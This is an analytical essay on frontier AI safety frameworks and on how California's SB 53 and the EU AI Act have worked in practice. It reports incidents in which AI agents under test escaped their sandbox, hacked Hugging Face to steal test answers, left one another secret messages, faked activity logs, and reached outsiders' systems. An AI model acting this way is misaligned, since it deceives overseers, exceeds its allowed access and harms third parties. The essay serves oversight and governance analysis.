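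In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that some outsiders now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund see value in a company being honest about what it will do under competition, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

### OpenAI's framework and the competitor clause

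OpenAI introduced its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). It rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI rewrote the framework on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

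That contrast makes the change look larger than it was. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. The new "high" rating describes a model's abilities, and the safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The more important change is that the new version drops the common scale for measuring the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the new version "clearly better", especially on misaligned models used inside the company, but criticizes it for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

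This gap became more important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber abilities. OpenAI published this the day after reaching the conclusion, sooner than any of the state laws would have required. Its framework calls for safeguards on such a model even during development, but OpenAI decides when those safeguards are good enough.

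The April 2025 rewrite also added the clearest example of a competitor clause. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Fortune reports that this could extend to releasing a critical-risk model. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders can easily check only the public announcement.

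OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company planned to address persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and by monitoring use. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi found this unconvincing because the old "critical" level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Terms of service would do little against someone who had stolen such a model.

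OpenAI had dropped harmful manipulation from its voluntary framework, but the subject has since returned to its documents through the EU code, which lists it as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, covers both harmful manipulation and loss of control. Similarly, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, which SB 53 and the EU code both cover.

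### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety framework. The first set "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to the summary on the AGORA database's page for Google DeepMind (2024). The February 2025 version added measures against models that deceive their developers while appearing to behave well (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September 2025 Google added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the new level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. The same version widened oversight of models used inside the company.

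Google's list of risks grew while its wording on pauses became softer. In 2024 it wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or take additional measures, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it wrote only that its response plan "may" involve a hold. It also warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it could apply before any competitor had released a dangerous model.

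The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The EU code, which Google has signed, requires companies to guard against the same two groups. Google strengthened its protection against insiders 11 months after Anthropic had narrowed its own. Frontierrisk considers the update an improvement overall, but criticises the framework's thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

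| Company | Early promise | Later wording | How competitors affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay in two situations, otherwise consider pausing (2026) | Must delay only if it has a clear lead or every close competitor has strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | Release nothing above medium risk after safeguards (2023) | Release once safeguards sufficiently minimise risk (2025) | May lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
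| Google DeepMind | Put the model on hold or take additional measures (2024) | A hold is one possible response (2025) | Adoption of its protocols may depend on what others adopt |

### Can one company pause while others continue?

Anthropic said it withdrew its promise because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

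The strength of this argument depends on the risk. Someone who wants help making a known pathogen needs only one model that will give it, so withholding a second model with the same abilities may prevent little. For theft and loss of control, a competitor's recklessness is a poor reason for a company to relax its own controls, because each additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose five companies each plan to build a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe. If one company drops out, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 4.9% to 3.9%, even if the other four don't improve their safety.

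Competitor clauses also make each company's restraint depend on its least careful competitor. If one developer lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor, a third can cite both to justify lowering its own. Conditional promises could instead encourage restraint, with each company holding back because the others do, but only if companies can verify one another's precautions. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it often can't do this.

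Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless argues that one company's example can change the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this strategy, but the spread of safety frameworks from one company to twelve gives his account some support. The Seoul commitments also pushed companies to write frameworks, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

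The best evidence that a company can act alone is that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause nine months earlier, but it still accepted at least part of the burden that the promise would have imposed. Eleven days before the pause, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

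The pause shows that a company can restrain itself unilaterally, at least for a while, but management can reverse the decision, and pausing general release is not the same as pausing training. In his essay, Amodei rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favours slowing down, and wants legislation that includes embedded evaluators (outsiders with access similar to an employee's), limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

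Anthropic's policy suggests a legal solution in which third parties would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. If the same minimum applied to every frontier developer, a careful company would no longer be at a competitive disadvantage for meeting it. The enacted state laws do not set such a minimum, because they mainly hold each company to its own promises.

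## What the enacted rules have produced so far

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers for breaking them. New York's law starts in January 2027, and the main Illinois duties start a year later, so only California and the EU have a record to examine.

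### Frameworks under SB 53

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish its safety framework on its own website, but it does not require anyone to keep a list of the frameworks or check what they contain. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

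The two frameworks that outsiders have examined most closely differ in how much they commit the companies to do. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI promises to place the model in one of three tiers, each with set precautions. These are the four systemic risks in the EU's voluntary code, so California's Attorney General may be able to enforce a promise that is based partly on that code.

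Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on the models the company uses in-house. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI was easier to accuse because its promises were more specific. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" it complied and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations and rated Astra "critical"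 for cyber abilities.

That answer is fair for cyberattacks, because a reader can find the rating under another name, but poor for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which would keep its promise to assign them. But SB 53 also requires a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment made under the framework, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If the Midas Project is right about what is missing, OpenAI has probably broken either its promise to assign the tiers or its duty to summarize the assessment. If each release counts as one violation, it could owe at most $3 million.

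OpenAI takes little legal risk by saying it complies, even if it is wrong. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, but a California State Assembly list of late amendments includes an exemption for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

### The hack below California's reporting threshold

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment. They exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

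The public learned of the hack because OpenAI disclosed it. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but in this case OpenAI's own models carried out the attack.

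SB 53's reporting duty covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and faking logs looks like a clear case. The duty does not apply in a test designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. The more likely obstacle to requiring a report is the condition, added in September 2025, that the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. Under the July 2025 text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the faked logs within 15 days. Even under the final wording, the office could have argued that 700 agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack met the condition.

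Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about reporting, since that bill, like New York's June 2025 text, covered models that acted without a user's request. But both texts required a report only if the incident increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed its duty to report under them as well.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. The existing outside account, by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, omits much of what he would need. OpenAI limited the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. An investigator with legal powers could ask what OpenAI's managers knew in May and why testing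 continued.

A company can also miss an incident that its own model caused. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a fourth case, from January, in a set that the scan had missed. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

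All four cases happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. SB 53 did not require any of these cases to be reported either. A broader reporting duty would have helped only after Anthropic knew what had happened, which took about seven months in the January case. The prospect of showing transcripts to an outsider led to that case's discovery.

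### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers its models up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could see passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public but could not examine the underlying records. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. METR had received more material for a review in March, including an unredacted report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

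The October reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An argument from limited ability gets weaker with each new model, even if the company's precautions stay as good as they were. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

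Examples withheld from the public version led them to judge Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view and had no way to correct it.

METR had much wider access for two reviews that it published on 5 November, but it could show readers less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time for precautions. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered.

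METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording matched the central estimate but conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. The figure matters because Anthropic's commitments to delay a model depend partly on whether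 AI has doubled the pace of progress.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, some METR employees have close social ties to people at those companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. An accountant with similar ties to a client would often have to step aside.

METR appears to have judged Anthropic's work independently. In addition to the October criticisms, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. But the objection about power is sound, because Anthropic could have stopped these unfavourable reviews from appearing, although it chose not to. A less tolerant company with the same rights might block such reviews, and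 no enacted law would have prevented it.

These reviews also go further than any state law requires. METR assessed whether Anthropic's claims about risk were justified, whereas the Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a company followed its own framework.

### The AI Office's private dialogues

The EU AI Office can demand the evidence that Anthropic voluntarily showed METR. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's formal powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

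So far the office has preferred to talk with developers. According to the European Commission, in the year before the office could impose fines, it received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission announced in August that the office could now enforce the rules (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected the dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify. The office may use its formal powers if a dialogue does not resolve its concerns.

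Starting with dialogue makes sense for rules this new. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies exactly how good an evaluation must be, and a regulator that fined a company before explaining its expectations would probably spend years in court. Dialogue works less well if developers conclude that they will face no consequences for unsatisfactory answers.

The Commission, describing its own work, says the dialogues serve to improve companies' practices. Outsiders have little evidence to judge this by, because the Code requires companies to send their full model reports only to the AI Office. A researcher comparing two companies would not know, for example, if a dialogue had persuaded one of them to run a better test for biological weapons.

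### What the deleted provisions would have revealed

Several clauses that legislators and drafters removed would have addressed these gaps, though some would not have done so by now.

| What outsiders do not know | Deleted provision | Would it have helped by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI assigned the risk tiers it promised | Yearly audits in SB 53's July 2025 text | No: they would have begun in 2030. SB 1047's would have begun in 2026 |
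| What OpenAI knew about its agents in May | Duty in the same text to report any model that deceives its developer | Only if the irregular activity in May involved deception |
| How well Anthropic's monitoring works | Outside assessment of systemic risk in the EU code's March 2025 draft | Perhaps, but mainly by informing the AI Office |
| How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Publication of risk assessments for in-house models in SB 53's July text | Only in part: companies could have redacted trade secrets |

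The first gap would have been the easiest to close, because an auditor with access to OpenAI's files could find out in a day whether the tiers existed, without having to judge whether Astra was safe.

Restoring SB 53's July text would have helped least with the question of research speed, because the undisclosed facts there are most clearly trade secrets. A confidential report to a regulator suits such facts better. California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from in-house use, but it may learn little from them alone, since METR needed wide access to reach even an uncertain conclusion.

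### Which duties changed what companies do

The rules have most clearly changed what companies document and whom they inform. OpenAI produced a framework with promises on harmful manipulation and loss of control, for which its voluntary framework has no comparable ratings. In Europe, developers must now notify the Commission early about their most capable models, and they discuss their methods with a regulator. There is less evidence that the laws' requirements have led companies to test a model more thoroughly or release it later.

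The largest changes in conduct during 2026 were responses to that summer's incidents, not to the enacted rules. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. No law in force would have required this.

Much of SB 53 wrote existing practice into law. The office of its sponsor, Senator Wiener, said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. The clearest example is the duty to publish a report with each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised that developers whose system cards already disclose the required information would not need to write a separate report. Codifying a practice has some value even if nobody behaves differently at first, because a company that later wants to stop would have to break the law. This benefit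 will be visible only if a company under pressure keeps publishing when it would otherwise have stopped.

Outsiders do not yet have the access they would need to check compliance with the remaining duties. The summaries that developers send to California are confidential, as is most of what they send to the AI Office. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company followed the unpublished details of its procedures unless an employee reports a breach or the state investigates.

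Access may not be enough for auditors to assess the risk that a model escapes human control. Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its developer. Models may also do well on alignment tests because training taught them to pass.

Anthropic's August report shows the difficulty even though it is unusually well organised. Anthropic supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not detected is "very unlikely". A reviewer can look for gaps in the reasoning, as METR did, but cannot run a test that would disprove that claim. Cotra's argument is a reason to develop better methods before relying on audits of safety, but it does not weaken the case for checking whether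 OpenAI assigned its risk tiers, which requires no science.

### Is disclosure working?

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, is the fullest defence of California's approach since the law took effect. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" that lets legislators gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. They also think California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

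They reached these views by examining each component of the law and weighing the trade-offs in implementing it, with help from an advisory group. The result is a guide for officials, so it is better evidence of what the law needs than of how well companies have obeyed it. Some contributors now work for AI companies or the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group that first proposed "trust but verify", now works at Anthropic. Another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI.

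Singer and colleagues write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". SB 53 does little of this in practice, because it gives the state no regular way to check a company's records. In their recommendations on evaluation and incident reports, Singer and colleagues effectively admit that the verification part is unfinished.

Disclosure has nevertheless produced some useful evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* was based on Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. But Anthropic's voluntary policy called for the report, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack was also voluntary, so neither can be attributed to SB 53.

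The Midas Project's complaint is better evidence in the law's favour. A small non-profit with no inside access identified a possible violation by comparing a company's published promise with its published results. Before 2026, the same discrepancy would at most have embarrassed the company. Whether it now has legal consequences depends on whether the Attorney General pursues complaints like this one.

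*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation before the law took effect, objected that a company can escape an awkward commitment by publishing an updated policy. The group preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had passed it, before the governor's rewrite removed the release ban, and wanted federal agencies to be able to set minimum standards. The California record contains no evidence against the objection about updated policies, since the accusation against OpenAI concerns a promise that the company chose to make and can still withdraw.

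Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about whether it can adapt. After the Hugging Face hack, a spokesperson for Newsom defended the law to Mission Local, saying it was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier listed the inability to adapt among the law's faults. The law provides for yearly advice on changes, but only the legislature can make them, as with any other statute. Starting in January 2027, legislators will also have annual incident reports from the Office of Emergency Services. Under the office's interpretation of the threshold, the first report does not have to mention the Hugging Face hack.
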